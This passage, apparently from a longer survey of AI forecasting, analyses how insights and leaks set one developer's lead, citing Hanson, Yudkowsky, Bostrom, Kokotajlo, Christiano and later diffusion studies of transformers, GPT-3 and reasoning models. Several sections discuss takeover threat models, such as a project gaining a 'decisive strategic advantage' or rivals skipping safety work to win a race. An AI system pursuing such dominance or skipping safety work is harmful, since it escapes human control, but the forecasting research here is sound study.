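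How fast the insight leaks determines how long this large lead lasts. If it leaks after a month instead of a year, the team is still 17 times ahead, but only for a month. The two teams with thirty small insights each may have little lead over each other even if they keep their secrets for years. Faster leaks would make both systems better without putting either team ahead.

Whether a short lead matters depends on what the leader can do with it. A one-month lead makes little difference when a product takes four years to develop, but it would make a great deal of difference if an AI could improve itself as quickly as Yudkowsky expected. He and Hanson agreed that one team is more likely to get far ahead the faster an AI improves while everything else proceeds at the same speed. If the decisive improvements took weeks, information that leaked after about a year, as in Mansfield's survey, would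 reach rivals far too late.

Hanson's answer works best when the teams are about equally good and secrets leak equally in both directions. A team that learns its rivals' thirty insights and keeps its own thirty secret has sixty to their thirty, which puts it 17 times ahead without any single large discovery. This is roughly what Yudkowsky hoped the Singularity Institute would do. When one team is consistently faster, the size of its lead also depends on how long insights take to leak. If it makes 33 small discoveries a year and its rival makes 30, it stays three insights (33%) ahead when everything leaks after one year, and six insights (77%) ahead when everything leaks after two. For this reason, later models of leads treat the number of insights and the speed of leaks together.

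A lead also has to be large enough to matter commercially. An audience member asked about brain emulations that ran twenty times faster than people. Yudkowsky mentioned an analysis in which Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the 2008 debate, argued that a company whose emulations ran 10% faster than anyone else's would soon take the whole market. Hanson thought that even being twice as good at one thing was often not a big advantage, because customers care about many things at once. Yudkowsky conceded that this was true in practice, but blamed inefficient markets. He recalled a study that found fivefold differences in productivity between factories, where the less efficient ones took ten years to go out of business.

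## How the number of insights and the speed of leaks set a lead, 2011 to 2021

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how many important insights AI still needed and how quickly rivals would learn them. A simple model of two competing teams illustrates how much each factor matters, but its figures are invented. Between 2014 and 2021, several forecasters tried to estimate the real figures.

### Two equal teams

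Suppose AI will become 1,000 times more capable entirely through a fixed number of insights, each of which multiplies capability by the same factor. Two equally good teams look for them. Each has an even chance of finding any particular insight first, and the team that finds it keeps it secret for good.

If there is only one insight, whoever finds it is 1,000 times ahead. If there are ten, each roughly doubles capability. The teams find five each only about a quarter of the time, and on average one of them finds 2.5 more than the other. If there are sixty, each adds about 12%, and the average difference is 6.2. For an average difference of d out of n insights,

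$$\text{lead} = 1000^{d/n}$$

| Number of insights | Gain from each | Average difference | Lead at that difference | Chance of at least a tenfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 1 | 1,000 times | 100% |
| 10 | 2 times | 2.5 | 5.5 times | 34% |
| 60 | 1.12 times | 6.2 | 2 times | about 1% |

When there are more insights to find, the luckier team leads by a larger number of insights, but each is worth so much less that the team's lead in capability shrinks. This supports Hanson's point about teams with thirty different insights each.

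But a large number of insights evens out only luck, not differences in skill. Suppose one team is better and finds 60% of the insights. With sixty insights, it would typically have 36 to its rival's 24, which would put it four times ahead. With 6,000, it would have about 3,600 to 2,400 and would still be four times ahead. To get a tenfold lead by skill alone, it would have to find two-thirds of the insights.

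### Adding leaks

Secrets rarely last for ever. If every insight leaks after a fixed time, the number a team has to itself at any moment is

private stock = discovery rate × leak time

Suppose one team finds six insights a year, the other finds four different ones, and each insight leaks after six months. The first team then has three private insights and the second has two. Both know everything that has leaked, so the lead is one insight.

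If research becomes ten times faster and insights still take six months to leak, the leader's stock of private insights grows to 30 and its rival's to 20, so the lead grows to ten insights. If each insight doubles capability, the leader goes from twice as capable as its rival to about 1,000 times as capable. If each adds 12%, the leader goes from 12% more capable to only about 3.2 times as capable.

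If research becomes ten times faster but leaks do not, the lead in time stays the same. At the original speed, each team learns ten insights a year, counting both its own and those that leak to it. The second team is one insight behind, so it needs a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, to know as many as the first team knows now. When research is ten times faster, the second team is ten insights behind but learns 100 a year, so it still needs about five weeks. If leaks also become ten times faster, the lead falls back to one insight, which the second team makes up in about four days.

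### Few or many steps, shared or withheld

The two questions, how many insights there are and whether rivals learn them, give four combinations. For the bottom row of this table, we assume the teams find the sixty insights over six years.

| | Each insight leaks after a month | No insight ever leaks |
|---|---|---|
| One insight | 1,000 times ahead, for a month | 1,000 times ahead until the rival finds it independently |
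| Sixty insights | Usually level or about 12% ahead | About 2 times ahead, or 4 times if one team finds 60% |

Even if we were certain that AI depends on one insight, we couldn't tell whether the lead would last a month or many years. Knowing that secrets will hold also isn't enough to predict whether the lead will be a factor of 1,000 or a factor of two.

The table also assumes that teams can use an insight as soon as they hear about it. If the single insight leaks after a month but is useless without a module that takes two years to build, the lead lasts 25 months.

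### Short leads and open research

In 2014 Bostrom published a book about superintelligence, his term for AI far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the book's fifth chapter, gives his argument that a lead of a few months might be enough to give one project a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could stop all its rivals.

Leads of months or years were normal in the nuclear arms race. The United States was about four years ahead of the Soviet Union with the atomic bomb and one year ahead with the hydrogen bomb, but could not use either lead to stop the Soviet programme. Bostrom's claim therefore depends on AI gaining far more power in a few months than nuclear weapons gave the United States in four years.

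Three years later, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expected the race to become closer if developers published their code and discoveries promptly. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in how much compute and data they have, and more of them can work near the state of the art.

In a close race, a developer that pauses can lose its lead. Bostrom imagined a system that needs six months of safety work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a five-week lead that does this work could end up almost five months behind a rival that skips it. The more rivals there are near the front, the more likely at least one will skip it.

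Openness also affects who is likely to win. Bostrom expected that if every group had to make all the discoveries itself, large groups would have an advantage more than proportional to their size, unless the successful design turned out to be very simple. If everyone shared their work and the winner only had to add one final insight, he thought a group's chances should be roughly proportional to its size.

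Suppose one group finds insights twice as fast as another, at random times. The faster group finishes first 67% of the time if both need only one more insight, but about 94% of the time if each has to find ten on its own. Sharing can therefore give a small group a real chance of winning, though it also makes a large lead less likely.

That holds only if developers lack a final insight. If they mostly lack compute instead, sharing the algorithms favours whoever can pay for the most machines, probably governments and large companies. Bostrom thought a small group was more likely to make a critical discovery than to control most of the world's computing power. He did not know whether insights or compute would be scarcer, and he had no data on either.

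He also doubted that openness in 2017 would affect the end of the race much, since most ideas published then would have spread anyway by the time they mattered. A developer could publish early and become secretive later. But complete secrecy is hard to maintain, partly because many of the best researchers prefer employers who let them publish.

### Would leaks keep up with research?

When research speeds up, slow leaks give a leader a much larger private stock of insights. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that this could happen even if AI developed gradually in many places. He started from Christiano's expectation that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that at that speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would equal a 30-year lead in the industrial era.

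Kokotajlo thought a 30-year lead in technology would have been enough for one country to conquer the world. A single warship of a new type could sometimes defeat a whole fleet of the old type, and the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete within ten years. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could keep secrets better than a whole economy could.

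He expected leaks to become only slightly more frequent, because they depend on people, companies and governments, which would not speed up as much as research. On these assumptions, he gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to take over the world. He said he was not very confident about leaks and wanted someone to study them properly.

Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step in the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When everyone's research is ten times faster, a company needs ten times as many private ideas to stay the same number of months ahead. If most of its progress comes from ideas that everyone can use, its lead in months tends to shrink as the field speeds up.

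A large private stock of insights can still be dangerous despite the retraction. A team that is ten insights ahead may be far more powerful than its rival today, even if the rival could catch up in five weeks. This lead in capability matters more if the team can act immediately, but if it wants to pause for safety work, the number of months it is ahead matters more.

Keeping discoveries private also costs money, because a company that sells what it develops can spend the income on more research, while one that sells nothing needs other funding. Kokotajlo pointed out that investors and parent companies already funded AI research that lost money. DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, was losing roughly a billion dollars a year. But if the economy were growing very quickly, such backers would find it harder to match rivals who were selling their technology. A company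 could reduce this problem by selling only its AI system's answers.

### Citations and AI services

In 2018 Hanson proposed using citations to measure the other half of the problem, the size of the steps, on the assumption that researchers cite large advances more often than small ones. An earlier study had found that citations were spread among papers in nearly the same way in most of the disciplines it compared, once it divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A paper with 50 citations where the average is 10 is about as unusual as a paper with 10 citations where the average is 2.

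Hanson reasoned that if AI progressed in unusually large steps, a few AI papers would receive an unusually large share of the citations. He predicted that citations to recent machine-learning papers would be spread much as they are in other fields. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he added that the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. He also repeated that a big insight usually needs many small ones before it works.

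Soon after proposing the test, Hanson described one way it could mislead, though he thought it unlikely. Researchers might cite a paper according to its rank among papers instead of the size of its contribution. The best paper in one field might be 1,000 times as useful as the average paper and the best in another only ten times as useful, but their citation counts could look alike if both became the standard paper to cite. Citations also miss work that companies keep secret, and that work matters a great deal for the size of a lead.

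Yudkowsky had offered a different kind of evidence in AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017. It taught itself the board game Go without studying human games and became stronger than earlier versions that had studied them. He saw this as a large, sudden gain that made human knowledge of the game unnecessary. Hanson replied that one big earthquake should not change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He told AI Impacts that the Go programs were a real jump, but no larger than others in the previous seventy years of computing.

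Large steps would also make the arrival of AI harder to predict. If AI depended on a single discovery that was equally likely every year and took 200 years on average, there would be a 0.5% chance of making it next year. If AI depended on thousands of small discoveries, the date would be much less uncertain. Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away. AI has advanced much faster than he expected, but this doesn't show that he was wrong about the size of the steps, because small steps can also come quickly.

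In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) distinguished the size of discoveries from the range of tasks one system performs. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that advanced AI would consist of many specialised services, such as translation or planning, often from separate companies. A rival could then buy most of what it needed, as Compaq bought parts for its copy of the IBM computer.

Critics quoted in Hanson's post thought one system would do better. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that in vision and language, programs trained to do a whole task had beaten programs that engineers assembled from separate parts. Another critic argued that many complex tasks don't divide neatly and that several services might need the same abilities. Hanson answered that people had also expected capitalism to produce a few gigantic firms, but most companies still find it cheaper to buy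 many things than to make them. Large language models have since supported the critics' view, because a single model can translate, write programs and answer questions. But one system that does many tasks can come from thousands of small discoveries.

### Jumps in the historical record

Historical records offer a more direct way to look for large steps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a search through 38 trends, including the heights of buildings and the power of explosives, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting. The group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the record height for buildings had been rising by a metre a year, a new building 120 metres above the trend would be a jump of 120 years.

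Ten events clearly produced a jump of more than a century. For example, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT by weight to about twice as powerful over roughly a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. About 32% of the trends had at least one clear jump of a century or more, and these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in the average trend.

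When AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* included less certain cases, 15 of the 38 trends had a jump of at least a century and 20 had one of at least ten years. All of these figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the group looked for trends that might contain jumps. Both Hanson and Yudkowsky could find some support in the figures, since very large steps happen but most progress comes without them.

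Many small improvements can make a record jump suddenly, without one great insight. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, they were about four times faster than the fastest passenger liner, so years of gradual progress appeared in the record at once. Four of the ten largest such events involved the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

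Measuring jumps in years also makes them look large in slow fields and small in fast ones. If performance grows by 1% a year, a 100-year jump multiplies it by 2.7. If performance doubles every year, a tenfold jump equals just over three years of progress. Grace found no jump of ten years or more in the two AI trends, chess and image recognition, but a jump of far fewer years could still give one AI team a big lead in capability.

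How long a lead lasted after a jump varied widely. In 1986 researchers discovered that a ceramic could conduct electricity without resistance at about 30 kelvin, or 30 degrees above absolute zero, close to the highest temperature that theory seemed to allow. Other groups learned from the discovery which kind of material to try. The next year one of them found a related material that worked above 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin. By contrast, about forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s that was roughly five times as heavy as any before it. But the *Great Eastern* lost money for years, so shipbuilders had little reason to copy it.

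### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed with much of Hanson's side of the debate. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that someone would build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anyone built the powerful one. Even that version would transform the world, so the final step would not take everyone by surprise.

Christiano made a testable prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Growth would average about 19% a year for four years before it reached 100%. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

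In 2021 Yudkowsky replied that a system with 19 of 20 necessary insights might have almost none of the effect of a system with all 20. For example, the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, was almost finished an hour before it first worked, but it was of no practical use at that point. In the two-team model, by contrast, each insight doubles capability, so a system with 19 is half as capable as one with all 20.

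Yudkowsky also expected regulation and other obstacles to keep early AI from changing the economy much. He said that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would help little, because design no longer caused the delay. World output might therefore grow at its usual rate until an AI became powerful enough to get around such obstacles.

Christiano thought that large jumps were rare in technologies that many people were already trying hard to improve. He explained the gap between chimpanzees and humans the same way, arguing that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, while AI companies would try to make every version of their systems useful. Yudkowsky was not persuaded and repeated his earlier argument that an AI team might find a similarly powerful change in design.

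They also looked at Go programs. Christiano estimated that before DeepMind's work the best programs had improved by about 200 points a year on Elo, a rating system based on game results. By DeepMind's figures, its best program was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put DeepMind 11 years ahead. After allowing for more compute and for ratings that probably exaggerated the gain, his best guess was about ten years.

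Christiano accepted that this was a big jump, but noted that few people had put much money into Go programs before DeepMind did. He had first measured the gain in stones, a unit based on Go handicaps, and estimated that it came about six years ahead of schedule. Yudkowsky worried that someone had picked that unit in hindsight to make the progress look predictable, and said that Elo was the obvious measure. Christiano replied that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014. He pressed Yudkowsky for predictions about the next few years on which they would disagree, but they had trouble finding any.

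Even if they had known how fast takeoff would be, they could not have predicted the size of a lead from that alone. World output could double in four years while one company kept a large stock of private insights, or in one year while a dozen companies stayed level with one another.

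## Ideas and engineering in neural networks, 2012 to 2023

Neural networks took over AI research after 2012, when one of them won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, and each layer combines them using some of the network's weights. Researchers published most of what they learned over the next decade, so we can date many of their ideas and see when other groups began using them. Some of the most useful ideas can be stated in a line and spread within months. But after the American company OpenAI published the method behind its language model GPT-3 in 2020, the first successful attempt to copy the model took almost two years.

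### Residual connections

By 2015, adding layers to a neural network often made it worse, though it should have made the network more capable. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained networks at Microsoft on 1.28 million labelled photographs. A network with 18 layers misidentified 27.94% of new photographs, and one with 34 layers misidentified 28.54%. The deeper network also did worse on the photographs used to train it, so memorising them does not explain its higher error. It could have matched the shallower network if its extra layers had passed their input along unchanged, but training did not produce that result.

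The team's remedy was the residual connection, which adds the input of a few layers to their output:

$$y = F(x) + x$$

Here x is the input, F(x) is what the layers compute from it, and y is what the next layers receive. Suppose the input is 5 and the best output is 5.2. The layers would have to produce 5.2 without the connection, but only 0.2 with it, and if no change to the input would help, they can produce zero. The connection cut the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%, and the team went on to train networks with 152 layers.

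A rival who knew about residual connections needed almost nothing else to use them. They add no weights and hardly any calculation, and programmers could build them with standard software. The 34-layer residual network needed only 18% as much calculation as a well-known earlier network with 19 layers. By March 2016, three months after the original paper, a follow-up, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), cited a Google team that had put residual connections into its own design. In August, *Residual CNDS* (2016) described adding them to another design. Other groups probably began using the idea before these dates, since citations lag behind use.

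Microsoft probably could not have kept the idea to itself for long. Researchers had studied shortcuts between layers for years, and another group was working at the same time on a similar design with adjustable gates on the shortcuts.

### The attention step

Language networks used to process text one word at a time. The best known, the LSTM, kept a running summary of the earlier words. In June 2017 Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. The transformer compares all the words with one another directly, in a step called attention.

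For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers. The query represents what the word is looking for, the key what it offers to other words, and the value the information it passes on. The network scores each pair of words by multiplying one word's query by the other's key, number by number, and adding up the results. It then turns the scores into percentages and uses them to blend the values:

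$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all the words, d_k is the length of each key, and softmax is the function that produces the percentages. In a sentence about a cat on a mat, the word "it" might have scores of 16 for "cat" and 0 for "mat". If each key has 64 numbers, the network divides these scores by 8 to get 2 and 0. If we ignore the other words, softmax then gives "cat" 88% of the weight and "mat" 12%. Without the division, "cat" would get more than 99.9999%, and training would have almost no effect on how the network used "mat".

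Researchers already used attention of this kind, and Vaswani and colleagues added only the division to the formula. Their bigger change was to build the whole network around attention, so that a computer could process all the words of a training text at once. As *Machine Learning* (2025) explains, the transformer also has a residual connection at every attention module, so Google's design used Microsoft's idea from 2015.

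A competent programmer can write the transformer's attention step in a few lines. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) adapted it to hyperbolic geometry within eleven months of the transformer's publication, and others had probably used it sooner. The transformer therefore spread quickly, but later experiments suggest that most of its benefit went to groups with a lot of compute.

### "Let's think step by step"

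Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that one sentence could greatly improve a language model's arithmetic. They put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. They then gave it the question and its own reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", to get a final answer.

| Model | Test | Without the sentence | With it |
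|---|---|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-3 | MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| A later version of GPT-3 | GSM8K (school maths problems) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Google's PaLM | MultiArith | 25.5% | 66.1% |
| Google's PaLM | GSM8K | 12.5% | 43.0% |

The sentence lowered the score on one test of common sense from 68.8% to 64.6%. It raised the score on a puzzle about coin flips from 12.8% to 91.4%, but much of that gain came from how the researchers asked for the final answer. When they asked with a different phrase, the model scored 53.8% without the sentence and 87.8% with it. Other researchers had already shown that worked examples help, and eight examples raised the MultiArith score to 93%. The sentence achieved much of the same gain without examples.

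An idea like this takes no time to rebuild, because the sentence is the whole method, but it is useless without a large model. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 over the internet, and Kojima's team, based mainly at the University of Tokyo, used it for their main experiments. So researchers who could never have trained such a model could still discover something new about it. By December, the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) listed the paper alongside several others on related methods, including attempts to teach small models to reason. Developers have since trained reasoning models to work through problems step by step without a prompt telling them to.

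### Rebuilding GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model was a transformer with 175 billion weights, far more than its predecessor. The paper gave the design and the training settings, but OpenAI kept the weights and the training software. Ben Cottier studied what other groups did next in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a project he finished in December 2022. This table gives his dates for some of the models, several of them estimates:

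| Model | Developer | Training finished | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | Better |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up | June 2021 | Similar |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | Better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers | January 2022 | Worse |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | Similar |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an open collaboration | July 2022 | Similar |

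Only EleutherAI and Meta were explicitly trying to replicate GPT-3. Meta succeeded and published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier puts the whole OPT project at 78 days, including 33 days of training. The 23-month gap therefore overstates how long copying took, since most of it passed before Meta started or after it finished.

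Meta also paid much less for OPT-175B than OpenAI paid for GPT-3. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 cost $49 million in compute, including preliminary experiments, and took a core team of 25. OPT-175B cost about $6 million and took 11 people. Meta's imitation cost was about 12% of the original, compared with an average of 65% for the products Mansfield studied. But Meta used newer chips that were up to six times as efficient. Without them, it might have paid up to $36 million, or 73% of OpenAI's cost. Better chips may therefore explain most of the saving, though the estimates are very rough and GPT-3 could have cost from $15 million to $130 million.

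### Compute, skill and money

Cottier thinks compute was the main obstacle for most groups, followed by engineering skill. He estimates that in a typical project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. He was 85% confident that every publicly known model like GPT-3 had come from a company with more than $10 million, or from a partnership with one.

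Skill and money could partly replace each other. Cottier estimated that one of the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with about $2 million of compute, and that four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it with $10 million. The larger budget would have covered more failed attempts and less efficient training.

EleutherAI had experienced people but little money. CoreWeave, a cloud company, let it use chips for free because CoreWeave wanted to test them and learn what large models require. Even so, the largest model EleutherAI could train had 20 billion weights. Sid Black, one of its main contributors, thought the group could probably have replicated GPT-3 with more chips. Cottier was sceptical, and Black later put the chance at 40% to 50%.

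The published details helped less than the compute did. EleutherAI copied OpenAI's training settings, which Cottier thinks saved about a month. He estimates that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by two months, but Meta by only two weeks. The chip maker Nvidia had released Megatron-LM, software for training large models across many chips, and Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all used it. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-3's predecessor said that a high-school student could do the same with this software and enough money. Other groups could now get some of the skill in a finished product, as happened when machines replaced "golden hands" in copying DNA.

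### What publicity did

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier thinks they lacked the insight that such models were useful and would improve predictably with size. After seeing GPT-3, they built their own. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up each company's work by six months, with a plausible range of one to 18 months.

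This resembles the effect of Hiroshima on the Soviet bomb programme, but there is less evidence for it. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that the company had begun building larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier estimates that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than experts would have expected from the trend in compute. He could not tell whether rivals reacted to private information, to the paper, or to the excitement when people posted the model's output on Twitter.

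If Cottier is right, a short insight was enough for two companies that already had everything else. Smaller groups that heard the same news still had to find the compute. Cottier studied only nine models and relied on interviews and judgement for many of his estimates, so his conclusions are better evidence for the order of the obstacles than for their exact size.

Publication dates also made the race look less close than it was. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but did not publish it for another year, during which most outsiders would have thought OpenAI was still ahead. OpenAI had also delayed its paper, by about four months on Cottier's estimate.

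### A few large gains in efficiency

One 2024 estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which ideas were responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablation, removing one improvement at a time from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the changes mattered little, but moving the step that keeps a layer's numbers in a steady range reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, a better method of adjusting the weights by 1.67, and a better way of representing word order by 1.44. The gains overlapped. Reversing four changes together gave a factor of only 1.33, although their separate factors multiplied to 3.55. The researchers compare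 this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes to see how each improved with more compute. The results fit a simple curve:

$$L - 1.9 = A \times C^{-\alpha}$$

In the equation L = 1.9 + A·C^(−α), L is the model's error in predicting text, 1.9 is the part no model can remove, C is compute, and A is a constant for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A thousandfold increase in compute therefore cuts the transformer's avoidable error by 47% and the LSTM's by 37%, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. It was about eight times as efficient in small models, and the curves imply a factor of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017.

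Extending the curves to the compute of a notable model in 2023 gives these gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares use a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply, so a tenfold gain counts as half of a hundredfold one. The better balance between model size and training text is another insight that can be stated in a few words. Researchers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. DeepMind published the correction in 2022, and Cottier estimates that it cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by about a factor of three.

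The size of the total gain is much less certain than which changes contributed most to it. The largest transformer in the scaling tests had 29 million weights, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. When the team varied the gap between the two exponents by 25%, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, and a different assumption made the range much wider. The two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain. But better tuning might have improved the LSTMs, and the team did not test changes in the training data.

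### Large steps without a large lead

These results support Yudkowsky's expectation that a few insights would matter far more than the rest. But the transformer counts as one step partly because researchers adopted it as a package of attention, residual connections and several other parts, some of them years old. Counting the parts separately would give more steps, each of them smaller.

The transformer, the largest step in this period, did not give Google a lasting lead. Google researchers published it in 2017, and three years later OpenAI used it to build a language model that surprised Google. This is close to the case in the model of two competing teams where a single large insight leaks at once.

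However, groups that received the insight did not benefit equally. Gundlach and colleagues found that, at a small scale, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 might amount to a factor of only about 20, less than the gain from better chips over a decade. A university laboratory could read the same papers as Google and get a small fraction of the benefit. It might not recognise a good idea, because an improvement that matters at large scale can look modest, or even harmful, in a small test.

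*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a simple model of an extreme case, in which better algorithms stop helping once a developer lacks the compute to use them. In that case, a rival that learned all the leader's secrets would still be behind until it had more chips.

Later work attributes more of the progress to data. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), combined public training methods and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods 3.7 times. This is consistent with Gundlach's result, because Patel and Han's comparison starts two years after the transformer appeared. They also tested only small models, which probably benefit more from careful selection of text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that data quality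 and a few changes that work best at scale may explain most of the measured gains.

A text collection is a module, because someone has to gather, clean and filter it. The idea of choosing better text is easy to pass on, but a rival who hears it still has to do most of the work. Patel and Han could run their test because other groups had released their collections.

### Two readings of GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and did not disclose its size, design or training data. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things rather than a few big ones. That sounds like Hanson's view of progress. Others thought the improvement came mostly from applying much more compute to the same simple design, with engineering to make it run on so many chips. That sounds more like Yudkowsky's view of architecture, although he had not expected extra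 compute to achieve so much.

A hundred changes that each made training 2% more efficient would together make it about 7.2 times as efficient (1.02¹⁰⁰) if none of them overlapped. If they overlapped as much as the four changes that Gundlach's team reversed together, the gain would be only about 1.6 times. The essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) describes the period from 2022 to 2024 mainly as one of scaling up models and data. This evidence suggests that GPT-4's extra ability came more from scale and data than from many small improvements.

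But efficiency is a poor measure of what small improvements do. Patel and Han argue that work on models mainly made it possible to use more compute. As models grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out and chips can spend too long waiting for data. Fixing one of these problems may save no computation in a small test, but a large training run may fail without the fix. Both readings can therefore be true, with compute and data providing most of the gain and many small improvements making them usable.

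The two readings differ more on what a rival would have needed. If GPT-4 was mainly a larger version of a known design, a company with enough chips and good engineers could have matched it without learning OpenAI's secrets. If a hundred unpublished improvements were essential, the company would also have had to rediscover them or hire people who knew them. Either way, a group without a large supply of chips could not have built GPT-4, even if it had read all the published papers.

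## How the method behind reasoning models spread, 2024 to 2025

Reasoning models are a better test than GPT-4 of whether keeping ideas secret holds rivals back, because OpenAI disclosed too little about GPT-4 for outsiders to tell which ideas mattered. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar scores, and published its training method and weights. The main idea is to let the model write reasoning of any length before it answers, and to reward it when the final answer is correct.

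### Rewarding correct answers

Developers often improve a language model by training it on good answers that people have written. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how this method was used to train R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1.

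Each training step used 32 questions, such as competition maths problems. The model wrote 16 separate attempts at each, giving its reasoning first and then its final answer in a marked place. A simple program then scored every attempt. For maths it compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming it ran the code on test cases. Attempts also earned credit for following the format, but nothing for the quality of the reasoning.

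The next step was to compare each attempt with the others at the same question:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean of the 16 scores}}{\text{standard deviation of the 16 scores}}$$

Here r is the attempt's score and A is how much better or worse it did than the group. Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how far the model can change at once. The team ran 10,400 of these steps, during which the model wrote about 5.3 million attempts.

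R1-Zero learned to check its work without being shown how, presumably because attempts that included checking were correct more often. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common during training, and its answers grew much longer. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Ten months of rumours

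OpenAI had been interested in this kind of model for years. The Decoder relays a report that Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, started a project in 2021 to give a language model more time and compute for each answer. By 2022 another OpenAI team was teaching models to solve high-school competition problems, according to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with the reinforcement learning behind DeepMind's Go programs as a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories, but OpenAI's rivals did not know that it was getting this to work.

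The first public hint of the method came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then took him back. Reuters reported that some people at the company thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough. With no product to try and almost no detail, analysts and bloggers built theories on the name alone, as Romero (2024) recalls in *OpenAI Project Leaked*. A popular guess was that Q* combined Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, with A*, a method of searching through possible paths.

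A much more informative leak followed in July 2024. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) reported that the project was now called Strawberry and that how it worked was a closely guarded secret even inside OpenAI. But one source said it changed how the company adapted a model after the main training on text, and another said it resembled STaR, a 2022 method from Stanford. STaR trains a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning leads to a correct answer, which is close to the idea behind R1-Zero.

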